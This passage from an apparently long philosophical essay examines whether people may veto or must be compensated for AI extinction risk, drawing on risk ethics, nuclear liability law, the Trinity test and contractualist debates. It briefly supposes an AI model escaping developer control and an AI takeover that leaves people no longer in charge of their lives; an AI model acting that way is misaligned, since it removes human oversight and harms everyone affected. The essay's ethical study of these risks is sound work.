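Counting only total benefits would let a factory owner endanger one person to enrich another. Requiring a benefit for each person at risk would forbid most traffic, because a resident of Stockholm gains nothing when strangers drive past. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks of the same kind, as drivers do, but this rule is still too strict. A factory near your home might make a product you never use, while a distant factory makes one you do use. Some of the distant factory's neighbors use the product made near you. Each group bears a small risk for the other's benefit, so Hansson widens the rule to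 cover whole systems of risk-taking that work to a person's advantage.

His last amendment deals with a society in which the upper class leads protected lives while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. This system is unfair even though it works to everyone's advantage. In its final form, the rule permits exposing someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

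AI could pass this test even though the farmer imposes no risk in return. It might benefit her through better medicine or cheaper food, as the distant factory benefits its customers. But she would have to receive a fair share of the gains. If AI made its investors immensely rich and gave her only slightly better weather forecasts, she would be like Hansson's lower class, except that she and the investors would run the same risk of extinction.

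Deciding which system to assess is more difficult. Suppose modern technology as a whole adds 20 years to her life on average, and one reckless AI project takes away two. She still gains 18 years, so a developer could say that the project belongs to a system that benefits her. But she would gain the full 20 if the project were dropped and the rest of modern technology kept. Unless the test compares the system with and without each dangerous part, developers could justify almost any project by citing the benefits of vaccines and electricity.

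Under Hansson's rule, gains for billions of others cannot justify AI that leaves one person worse off. This is close to a veto, but her objection depends on whether AI leaves her worse off, not on whether she refuses it. Someone who receives a fair share of the benefits cannot block AI merely because she dislikes it. Among 8 billion people, though, some will always want little that AI can give them, so in practice the rule could be as prohibitive as a veto. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it needs further specification. An obvious fix is to let developers pay the people who would otherwise lose.

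### Paying a neighbor or stopping him

Fletcher says explicitly that people who bear the larger share of an unequal risk have a claim to money but no right to stop the activity. Society's interests, he writes, may often require an uneven distribution of risk. He discusses a 1910 Minnesota case in which a ship's captain kept his vessel tied to a dock during a two-day storm. The storm battered the ship against the dock and caused $500 in damage. The court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably, and an earlier case had recognized a right to moor in a storm even without the dock owner's consent, but the court still made the shipping company pay for the damage.

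So the fact that AI's risks are non-reciprocal supports compensation, which Fletcher calls a "surrogate" for the right to equal security, but does not by itself support a veto. When nobody would be left to pay or be paid, compensation is impossible, and an objector can argue that she is owed the security itself. A developer can answer that society may still need the activity. Fletcher's account does not settle this dispute, because he always combines permission to create the risk with a duty to pay for the harm.

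Nozick discusses the choice between the two remedies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictures each person's rights as a line around her and asks whether others are forbidden to cross it or may cross it if they compensate her. Full compensation must leave her no worse off than if they had not acted. No payment after death can do that, so a rule that allows crossings only with full compensation afterwards would never permit a project that kills people.

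Nozick also considers when people may act before any harm occurs. In his imagined society without a government, most people hire an agency to protect them, but a few independents punish wrongdoers themselves. An independent might mistakenly punish, or even kill, an innocent person. Nozick argues that the agency may stop the independent beforehand if this is likely enough, even if it isn't certain. The agency acts for its clients, who let it exercise their right to defend themselves. This is nearer to an individual veto than anything in Fletcher, because a person could appoint a government to stop an AI company on her behalf once the danger was high enough.

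According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick thinks the ban on private enforcement is morally necessary but requires compensation, because the independents give up something valuable for everyone else's safety. Critics of AI rarely mention this condition. If it also applies to AI, the public might owe something to companies that it forbids to train more powerful models. But nobody would owe Smith's gunman anything for stopping his game, so whether the companies are owed compensation depends on whether training these models is a legitimate activity or one they never had any right to pursue.

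### Nuclear power beyond its insurance

In the 1950s Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, even though the industry might be unable to pay for its worst accidents. The companies refused to take part without a limit on their liability, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the total that the victims of one accident could recover. By the 1970s the cap was $560 million.

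According to Chief Justice Burger, $315 million of the money in 1978 would have come from the operators of the country's 63 private nuclear plants, at $5 million per plant. Private insurance would have paid $140 million, the most insurers then offered, and the federal government the remaining $105 million. *Accidents and Bookies* (Environmental Law Reporter, 2011) reports that a government-sponsored study had forecast that a major accident at a fairly small plant would kill 92 people, injure 200 and cause $1.7 billion in damage. The combined $560 million would have covered about a third of that damage.

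People living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued, along with an environmental group and a labor union. In 1977 a federal judge agreed that the liability cap was unconstitutional. Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) summarizes his ruling that the law allowed the destruction of property without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of accidents on a few citizens. He also thought the law encouraged carelessness.

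The Supreme Court reversed his decision a year later in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). The justices relied on the extremely remote chance of an accident whose damages exceeded the cap, and on Congress's promise to take whatever further action was necessary if one happened. They also thought that victims might do better under the Act than without it, because suing an uninsured company could take years and end in its bankruptcy, whereas the Act set up a fund and excused victims from proving fault. Chief Justice Burger answered the concern that the cap would encourage carelessness by pointing out that plants still needed licenses and that the utility itself would suffer "perhaps the largest damages" in an accident.

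The case shows that American law has permitted a grave risk without full insurance and over the objections of the people living nearest to it. It is weaker evidence about what is morally right, because the Court asked only whether Congress had acted irrationally and placed the burden of proof on the residents. The Court let them sue because the plants would warm two nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation, and it did not decide whether the danger of a nuclear accident also gave them a right to sue.

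The Court's reasons also apply poorly to extinction from AI. A risk of 10 percent, or even 1 percent, isn't extremely remote, and Congress could not take further action after extinction. AI developers would lose everything too, which resembles the utility's exposure, but the Court mentioned that exposure alongside a detailed licensing process. The comparison works much better for a serious accident that society survived. A law could require AI companies to contribute to a common fund, as the nuclear operators had to, and pay victims without proof of fault.

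An AI company's liability is limited even without a statutory cap, because no company can pay more than it owns. If a company is worth $1 trillion, an accident that causes $1 trillion in damage would ruin it, and so would one that causes 50 times as much. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives the company no additional reason to prevent the larger accident.

Requiring full insurance in advance would not solve this, because it would bring back the paralysis problem. No insurer could pay a claim for extinction, so the requirement would forbid every project with any chance of causing it, even a chance of one in a trillion.

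### What 1 percent would cost

Developers could still pay everyone if they did so before creating the risk. Hurd thinks Fletcher's theory implies that people "should be taxed for risks, not sued for harms", because a person loses equal security as soon as the risk begins. She regards this as a defect in a theory of accident law, which has always required an actual harm, but it is an advantage when a catastrophe would leave nobody to sue.

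If a life is worth $1 million, a figure used here for illustration, a 1 percent risk of death would cost $10,000 per person. For 8 billion people, that is $80 trillion.

| Risk of extinction | Payment to each person | Total for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $80 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $800 trillion |

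World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a 1 percent risk would cost about two-thirds of a year's output. A 10 percent risk, which is lower than Hubinger's estimate, would cost almost seven years of output. A large company could afford the one-in-a-million risk in the first row of the table, but few people would demand a veto over a risk that small, so the scheme is least needed where it is most workable.

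Raising $80 trillion would also be difficult. If governments collected it in taxes, people would mostly be paying themselves. If they printed it, prices would rise because there would be no more goods to buy. Only new wealth or a transfer from the developers and their investors could make everyone else better off. Even then, people would benefit little if the money arrived only a month before extinction.

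The price economists put on a life becomes unreliable at high risks. They estimate it from small risks, for example from the extra pay that workers accept for hazardous jobs. If a worker accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $100, dividing the payment by the risk values his life at $1 million. But he wouldn't necessarily accept certain death for that amount.

The method fails when the risk of death is too high for any payment to offset. Suppose death counts as zero, a person's life now has value *u*, and her life with the payment would have value *v*. If the risk of death is *p*, the gamble leaves her no worse off only if (1 − *p*) × *v* is at least *u*. At a 1 percent risk, the payment has to make her life about 1 percent better. At 20 percent it has to make her life 25 percent better, and at 50 percent twice as good. If no amount of money could improve her life by more than 25 percent,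 no payment could compensate her for a risk above 20 percent.

That limit would differ from person to person. Money can do more for someone in poverty than for someone who is comfortable, so a developer who bargained with each person separately would pay poor people the least to accept the risk. Many people also take dangerous jobs for the sake of their children, who keep the money if the worker dies. Extinction would kill the children as well, so wages for hazardous jobs probably understate what people would ask to accept this risk.

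Paying people is also different from asking their permission. If everyone can refuse the money, any of 8 billion people can hold out for more, and anyone who refuses every offer has a veto. If nobody can refuse, the payment is like the $500 for the dock, a price a court set for something the owner never agreed to sell.

### Could the benefits be the payment?

A developer might say that AI will create the wealth needed to compensate everyone, and that its benefits are themselves compensation. This avoids having to find $80 trillion. It may also avoid the limit on how much money can improve a life, because a cure that adds decades of healthy life could improve someone's life by far more than 25 percent. Bostrom argues that such gains could be enormous.

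Whether the benefits are large enough depends on the person. If a fair price for someone's risk is $10,000 and she has an even chance of receiving any benefit, the benefit has to be worth about $20,000 to her when it comes. Anything she pays for it must be subtracted, so a patient who pays $15,000 for a treatment worth $50,000 to her gains $35,000. Someone who is likely to die before the treatment arrives can expect to gain much less, although she also has fewer years to lose.

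Benefits of this kind differ from a payment because nobody owes them to her. The mine owner could take Rylands to court for his money, but the farmer cannot sue a company for failing to cure her disease. The company could change its prices, leave her country or go bankrupt after exposing her to the risk. For expected benefits to count as compensation, somebody should have a duty to deliver them, perhaps under a law that gives every person a share of the proceeds.

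### What Jeb is owed

Even a fair payment in advance may not be enough for the people who are actually harmed. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, examines this problem using the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so a thousand mild inconveniences cannot together outweigh one death.

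Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Each of 10 million people in his situation has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris from a plane. Debris hits Jeb, and he loses an arm. Contractualists disagree about when to assess his complaint. On the ex ante view, which assesses people's prospects beforehand, he can complain only of a tiny risk, which the benefits of flying outweigh. On the ex post view, which assesses the losses people will foreseeably suffer, the loss of an arm counts in full, because someone was almost certain to be hit.

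Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. An airline could promise that sum to anyone it injures, or give all 10 million people 50 cents in advance and nothing afterward. The two offers have the same average value to each person. If the airline raised the advance payment to a dollar, someone who cared only about averages would prefer the advance payment. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already had his dollar. He concludes that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why Jeb should get the $500,000.

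Defenders of the ex ante view might say that people have reason to reject the dollar because they fear ending up like Jeb or dislike risk. Endörfer replies that the airline could pay them a little more to cover this. Defenders might also say that everyone has a duty to help the injured. But a duty that only gets Jeb to a hospital leaves him far worse off than $500,000 would, and if the duty provides help worth $500,000, the ex post view would permit flying too.

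The same objection applies to the proposal that AI's benefits count as compensation. Suppose AI destroys a translator's livelihood but gives her children a free tutor. The tutor may be worth having, and her prospects may even have looked good on average before she lost her work. It would still be callous to call the tutor her compensation. On Endörfer's account, a society that can afford to compensate her for the loss should do so after it happens.

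He also says that when compensation is possible but ruinously expensive, the people who would have to pay can object as well, and the practice should usually stop. Congress drew the opposite conclusion about nuclear power and lowered the industry's liability when companies would not build without that protection.

Endörfer's view is much stricter about harms that no payment can repair. If falling debris would kill Jeb, and a ban on flying would harm nobody as seriously, planes should not fly over him. He allows an exception when people will die either way. Ambulances may speed if speeding saves two people for every one it kills, because each of the two has as serious a complaint as the one. AI developers could claim this exception if faster progress would save more lives than it risks.

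Endörfer's theory doesn't clearly imply that extinction risk must be forbidden even more firmly than flights over Jeb's farm. He writes about routine activities, which spread small risks over many people. He counts a harm as foreseeable if each of *n* people has a chance of roughly 1 in *n* of suffering it, or, as he also puts it, if somebody is almost certain to suffer it. The two descriptions give much the same result for debris from planes, but different results for extinction. At a 1 percent risk of extinction, each person's chance of dying is far greater than 1 in 8 billion, but there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies. If near-certainty is required, the theory forbids flights that will kill about ten people but doesn't rule out a gamble with everyone's life. That is hard to believe, and suggests that a view built for plane crashes needs a separate rule for disasters in which everyone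 dies together.

Endörfer recognizes that payment cannot make some conduct acceptable. Suppose a man loads five of a revolver's six chambers, fires it once at a stranger's legs and then compensates him in full. The stranger could object to how he was treated as well as to the injury. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's warning against turning compensation into "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". Airlines do not consult people like Jeb either, and few would compare them to the man with the revolver. But an airline takes elaborate precautions and can pay for the accidents that still happen. An AI developer that can do neither has much less to offer people in place of consulting them.

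## The Trinity test of 1945: a few people decide for everyone

Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared for a while that it would set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. The physicists could not have consulted the public, because the bomb was a wartime secret.

In 1942, a group of about eight physicists in Berkeley considered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. One was Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalls Edward Teller coming to the office and asking what an atomic explosion would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If the heat forced two nitrogen nuclei together, they would release energy. That energy might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse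 more nuclei, and the reaction could spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, called this a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated how easily the nuclei could fuse, found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Beforehand, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe understood this as a joke to relieve the tension, and says he himself worried that a component he had helped design would fail. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw a flash so much bigger and longer than he expected that his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited.

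### What the physicists calculated

Emil Konopinski studied the problem at Los Alamos, and in August 1946 he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report. A fire spreads only if the burning material heats its surroundings faster than it loses heat. In extremely hot air, nitrogen fusion would produce heat and electrons would radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it would escape without heating anything nearby.

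Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed two nuclei would react every time they collided. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

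It bothered them that the margin of safety shrank as the air got hotter. At around 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about twice the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters, far larger than anything then under consideration. In so large a fireball, another effect, Compton scattering, would drain the energy even faster.

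The three physicists left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Häggström compares this caveat to OpenAI's about GPT-4 and presents it as the state of knowledge when the test went ahead, but the physicists wrote it 13 months after Trinity and were also considering far more powerful hydrogen bombs. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. His letter is better evidence of doubt before the test, but it is still weak, since he was trying to show that a hydrogen bomb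 would be safe and had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier.

Bethe had a simpler argument for people who could not follow the calculations. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, he compared the air around an atomic bomb with the inside of a star, where nuclear reactions would be more frequent. Even in the sun, he noted, protons react with carbon so slowly that using up the carbon would take several million years, while a bomb heats the air only for a moment.

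### Three in a million

In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Nautilus, she wrote that Compton had decided to proceed only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk amounted to about 6,900 expected deaths, and a one-in-three-million risk to about 770.

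When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. In the 1991 interview, however, he said that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still haunted by the danger after the war. This makes it more plausible that Compton said something like what Buck reported, even if no calculation produced the number.

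It is hard to see how the physicists' calculation could have produced a probability. They compared energy gained with energy lost, which shows whether a fire will spread. A probability could only come from judging how likely they were to have made a mistake. If there was a 1-in-100,000 chance that they had overlooked something fatal, the risk was more than three times the limit of three in a million. Few people would trust a new and complicated calculation to be that reliable, so Compton could not easily have known whether the project met his limit, if he set one.

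### Secrecy, war and the strength of the physics

People cannot consent to a danger they have never heard of. Asking the world's permission would have told Germany and Japan about the bomb, and even a vote in Congress would have risked a leak. Bethe reassured a Senate committee that atomic bombs were extremely unlikely to ignite the air or the sea, as Time reported, but only after the United States had used the bomb.

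After the secret became public, even some physicists objected. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, who would win the Nobel Prize in Physics that year, wrote to Bethe about a planned underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He worried less about the world ending than about people turning against science if physicists seemed careless. AI companies have less excuse than the Manhattan Project for not asking the public, because they discuss the danger openly.

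One defense of the physicists is that in 1942 they had reason to fear Germany would build the bomb first. Many people would have accepted a minute risk of extinction to prevent that, so the physicists could claim their hypothetical consent. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, almost ten weeks before Trinity. The United States was still fighting a terrible war against Japan, which gave many people a reason to want the bomb, but nobody expected Japan to build one first. The American government also answered to about 6 percent of the world's population, and it is less clear why a farmer in neutral Sweden should have accepted the risk.

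A better defense is that the physics was strong. Smith's gunman fires at the sleeping stranger without knowing whether the chamber is loaded. Someone who has taken the revolver apart and found that it cannot fire does nothing comparable by pulling the trigger, although a bystander who hasn't seen the inspection might be terrified. If Bethe was right that the physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere before the test, Trinity resembled the second case. A serious flaw in their inspection was that they were also building the bomb, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from checking their work.

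The physicists could assume the worst about the quantity they had not measured and still show that the fire would go out. AI developers have no similar defense, because no theory of AI lets them assume the worst about a model's motives and still prove that the model cannot escape control.

### Two programs for eight billion people

The Trinity test raises the question of whether a risk is harder to justify because everyone bears it together. Suppose two programs each expose all 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. In the independent program, each person's fate is separate, so about 8,000 people will die, and almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300. In the shared program, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 8 billion die, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both programs.

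Most people probably find the shared program more frightening. Contractualists like Scanlon have surprising difficulty agreeing with them.

The ex ante view looks only at people's prospects, so each person's strongest objection to either program is that it exposes them to a one-in-a-million risk of death. People take risks like this for modest benefits, so on this view a modest benefit to each person could justify either program, and a benefit that justifies one also justifies the other.

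According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon originally defended the ex post form. On that view, each of the thousands of people who will foreseeably die in the independent program can object to death itself, not merely to a small risk of it, and a modest benefit does not outweigh that objection. In the shared program, the foreseeable result is that nobody dies.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, works out what this implies with a series of cases about a comet carrying a deadly pathogen toward the United States. The government can stop it with a method that makes one Florida resident, Bob Johnson, lose his leg, or with one that gives each of 40 million Californians a 1-in-40-million chance of dying. In one case, a giant roulette wheel selects exactly one Californian to die. In another, 40 million guns each have an independent 1-in-40-million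 chance of firing, which makes the chance of at least one death 63 percent and of at least two 26 percent. In the last case, a gas has a 1-in-40-million chance of turning toxic and killing all 40 million.

An ex post contractualist can rank the Californians in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, and reduce the objection at each rank according to the chance that the person in that position survives. With the wheel, the worst-off Californian is certain to die, so their objection to death counts in full and outweighs the harm to Johnson's leg. With the guns, the worst-off Californian has a 63 percent chance of dying and still has a very strong objection. With the gas, all Californians live or die together, so even the worst-off has only a 1-in-40-million chance of dying, and no single Californian's objection comes near Johnson's.

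The difference is even larger between the two programs for 8 billion people. In the independent program, the worst-off person is practically certain to die, and so is the 7,000th worst-off. In the shared program, everyone has a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If one man would lose his leg if either program were stopped, this kind of ex post contractualism requires stopping the independent program but allows the shared one, which could kill everyone.

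One could avoid this by adding up the 8 billion small objections, but contractualists have a reason not to. Scanlon illustrates it with a worker, Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If the viewers' annoyance could be added up, enough viewers would justify leaving Jones in pain. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists should accept the gas, and regards this as a weakness of their view. They criticize the ex ante view for giving too little weight to victims nobody can name in advance, but accepting the gas also gives such victims too little weight.

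### Is the verdict acceptable?

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, does not find this result so strange. In her example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for treatment that will save ten patients or fund AI safety research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI disaster that would kill all of them, and the research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives on average. If the 100 million risks were independent, Arthur could tell the ten patients that he expected to save about 50 other people instead. But the risk is shared, so he would be letting ten people die for a 1-in-2-million chance of saving anybody.

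Curran adds that people should accept a small risk for the sake of someone in serious danger. If a man sees a child choking across a dangerous road, he should cross, even though a car might hit him. If his own tiny risk does not excuse him from helping, she argues, other people's tiny risks should not take priority over patients who will otherwise die.

Her argument is persuasive about whom to rescue, but creating a risk is different from failing to remove one. The man crossing the road risks his own life. He would need a much better reason to drive at a crowd, even if he was very unlikely to hit anyone. A person threatened by an AI project is objecting to what a company does to her, so she may have a stronger complaint than someone Arthur declines to protect.

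Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, rejects Curran's conclusion even about rescues. He imagines a choice between removing a 1-in-10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will die and saving 100 Texans who will otherwise certainly die. The standard ex ante and ex post views both favor saving the Texans, although helping the New Yorkers would save 800 lives on average.

Francis tests the ex ante view with a lottery that will select 800 of the 8 million New Yorkers to die. Someone can save either those 800 or one Californian named Ted. Because each New Yorker faces only a 1-in-10,000 risk, the ex ante view implies saving Ted, which Francis finds absurd. He thinks the ex post view fails for a different reason. On that view, in effect, a person's tiny risk of death matters more when enough other people are in the same lottery, since somebody is then likely to die. But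 each person still faces only her own tiny risk, and Francis holds that the strength of one person's claim cannot depend on how many others have the same claim.

If he is right, exposing everyone to a risk, rather than one person, increases the number of claims against it but doesn't make any person's claim stronger. Francis thinks that claims against small risks of death can be added up even when they compete with certain deaths, because what each person stands to lose is just as serious. On that approach, the shared and independent programs seem equally hard to justify.

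Much of this puzzle depends on the probability being tiny. If a project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, each person faces a 10 percent chance of death before the outcome is known, and so does whoever turns out to be worst off. Under both forms of contractualism, everyone has a serious complaint that a modest benefit does not outweigh.

### No exit, no survivors, no descendants

People who think the shared program is worse need a reason other than each person's chance of dying. The inability to leave can't be that reason, because nobody can leave the independent program either. It may explain why both programs are worse than a local danger people can move away from.

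The independent program would leave about 8,000 grieving families, whom a fund could pay, while the shared catastrophe would leave no survivors to pay. If Endörfer is right that compensation is part of what justifies a risky practice, the shared program lacks part of that justification. But the independent program will almost certainly kill those 8,000 people, and compensation cannot bring them back. The shared program will probably never need to compensate anyone, so its inability to do so after a rare disaster surely does not by itself make it worse.

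Individuals might also prefer one program for personal reasons. In the independent program, a mother of two children has about a two-in-a-million chance of outliving at least one of them. In the shared program she has no chance of this, but the whole family has a one-in-a-million chance of dying together, compared with one in a billion billion in the independent program. The shared program is safer for her if she most fears burying a child, but far more dangerous if she most wants somebody in the family to survive. Contractualism can take account of such preferences, but they do not all favor the same program.

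The clearest difference is the end of future generations. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct, the process in which people die, from being extinct, the condition that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On further-loss views, being extinct is an additional loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war. If 80 million of 8 billion people survived, they could have descendants and perhaps rebuild civilization.

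Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing all those lives means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people now alive count. By that calculation, the shared program is more than a million times worse than the independent one. Häggström sympathizes with this kind of reasoning but now considers it an impractical detour, because a disaster that may kill us and our families within a few years is reason enough to act.

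It is also doubtful whether people who would never be born can object. Somebody living 300 years from now can complain if we leave a leaking waste dump under her house, but if we cause extinction, no such person will exist to complain. Torres reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns therefore concludes that, under contractualism, causing extinction would not be wrong if it did nothing bad to existing people against their will. Curran similarly argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with giving priority to the very far future.

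People alive today might try to object on behalf of their possible descendants, but a developer could also claim to represent those descendants, arguing that AI would give them longer and richer lives. Someone who values humanity's future has a strong reason to oppose the shared program. However, that reason concerns what the world would lose, and it does not clearly give any one person a right to refuse.

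### Jonas on gambling with humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas tried to turn the special importance of humanity's survival into a rule. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he describes an "element of wager" in human action. Almost anything a person does might turn out badly for others, so some gambling with other people's interests is unavoidable. But he concludes that humanity's existence must never "be made a stake in the hazards of action", as quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. The same prohibition covers humanity's essence, so it might also apply to an AI takeover that left people alive but no longer in charge of their own lives.

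Jonas ordinarily limits gambling with other people's interests, but he allows a leader to stake everything her people have to avert a supreme evil, as when a nation goes to war to escape destruction or slavery. This exception does not cover gambles meant merely to improve their lives. Jonas also does not extend it to humanity itself, so even saving a nation would not justify means that might destroy mankind. Compton's reported remark about accepting Nazi slavery fits this rule well, but his reported limit of three in a million does not, because Jonas names no probability at which staking humanity becomes acceptable.

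Jonas's reason for the rule, Torres explains, is that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for what they do. If they disappeared, morality would no longer exist in the physical world. The rule therefore protects the existence of morality rather than the rights of the individuals who would die. A right to refuse a risk normally includes the right to accept it, as a patient may accept a dangerous operation. But even if all 8 billion people voted to gamble with humanity's existence, Jonas's rule would forbid it. The rule is stricter than an individual veto, and it takes the decision away from individuals.

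Someone who holds an equivalence view will ask why humanity's existence matters apart from the people who would suffer or die. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would end without anyone being killed. Jonas must consider this a disaster that people have a duty to prevent, whereas Torres sees nothing bad in it. Those who share Parfit's view of the two wars will find Jonas more convincing, but they can consider extinction an enormous loss without accepting that no gain could justify risking it.

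Taken literally, "never" would forbid even crossing a street, so Jonas's rule needs a threshold too. An absolute rule also has terrible results when refusing the gamble would let billions of people die. Suppose a plague will kill 7 billion people but leave a billion survivors who can rebuild, and the only treatment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Jonas's rule forbids the treatment, since humanity would survive the plague. Jonas could avoid this by extending his exception for supreme evils to gambles with humanity's existence. But then someone would have to decide which evils are bad enough and how much risk they justify, and the rule would no longer exclude such weighing.

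Sometimes humanity is at risk whether a project goes ahead or not. If a project has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and would remove a 2 percent chance of extinction from something else, a rule against ever staking humanity's existence forbids the project, even though the project would make humanity more likely to survive. Aaronson's hope that AI will protect people from other dangers has this structure. A defender of Jonas could reply that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one, but the objection would then depend on who creates the danger as well as on humanity's survival.

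## Lawsuits against risks to everyone: nuclear tests, missiles and particle colliders

The Trinity test was secret, so nobody outside the Manhattan Project could have sued to stop it. By 1958 the United States was testing nuclear weapons openly, and people who feared the fallout sued. Later lawsuits challenged nuclear missiles in the Netherlands and a particle collider near Geneva. All of these lawsuits failed, but for different reasons, and only some of those reasons bear on whether a person has a moral claim against a risk that everyone shares.

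### Fallout over the whole world

The chemist Linus Pauling and other Americans sued the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, and the members of the Atomic Energy Commission. Foreigners joined them, including people from the Marshall Islands, where nuclear tests were taking place. They asked the court for an injunction forbidding the government to set off any nuclear weapon that produced radiation. They argued that fallout would injure them, the rest of the world's population and future generations. The islanders added that the explosions threatened their food supply.

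In *Pauling v. McElroy* (1958), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the plaintiffs on almost every point. Judge Keech found that their evidence did not clearly establish the harm they predicted, and that they had not shown that this harm outweighed the public interest in national defense. Congress had repeatedly funded the nuclear tests, knowing that scientists disagreed about fallout. He also held that none of the plaintiffs had standing to sue, which requires a threat to one's own legal interests.

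Shortly before the ruling, the plaintiffs added a request for money. The judge still treated the suits as attempts to stop official acts, because the plaintiffs had also written that their injuries "are not monetarily compensable". Endörfer considers a harm that no payment can repair a stronger reason to forbid an activity, but in Pauling's case, describing their injuries this way left the plaintiffs without a claim for damages, the kind of claim courts are most used to hearing.

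Thirty-nine plaintiffs appealed. In *Pauling v. McElroy* (1960), the D.C. Circuit ruled that they lacked standing, without weighing their evidence. It described them as "protestants, on behalf of all mankind" who faced the danger "in common with people generally", which was not enough under a 1923 Supreme Court decision. They therefore lost because the risk was universal, the feature that is supposed to strengthen the moral case for a veto. The judges added that defense and foreign policy belonged to Congress and the President.

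Pauling soon sued again. In *Pauling v. McNamara*, the plaintiffs asked for an injunction against all nuclear tests or, failing that, one that would take effect only if the Supreme Court of the Soviet Union issued a similar order. The conditional injunction was a clever answer to the objection, now raised by AI companies and governments, that stopping one country would merely help its rival. But it relied on a Soviet court being willing to restrain the Soviet government. The American courts dismissed this suit too, and the case ended in 1964.

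### Six thousand Dutch citizens

In 1984 the Dutch government agreed to accept 48 nuclear cruise missiles at a base near Woensdrecht if arms control talks failed. About 20,000 people sued to stop it. The Dutch Supreme Court considered their arguments and concluded that neither stationing the missiles nor using them as planned would violate international law. By then, a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had made the missiles unnecessary, and they never arrived.

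In 1990, 6,588 of these citizens complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears claims that states have violated an international treaty on civil and political rights. They said that preparing the base had violated their right to life by making them a target. They accepted that the violation had ended but still wanted the committee to recognize it.

The Dutch government replied that the complaint was an *actio popularis*, a case on behalf of the public at large. The citizens' lawyer answered that if a complaint could fail because it involved too many people, the treaty would be useless against large-scale violations. In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee agreed with him on this point, saying that any number of people may complain, provided that each of them is a victim.

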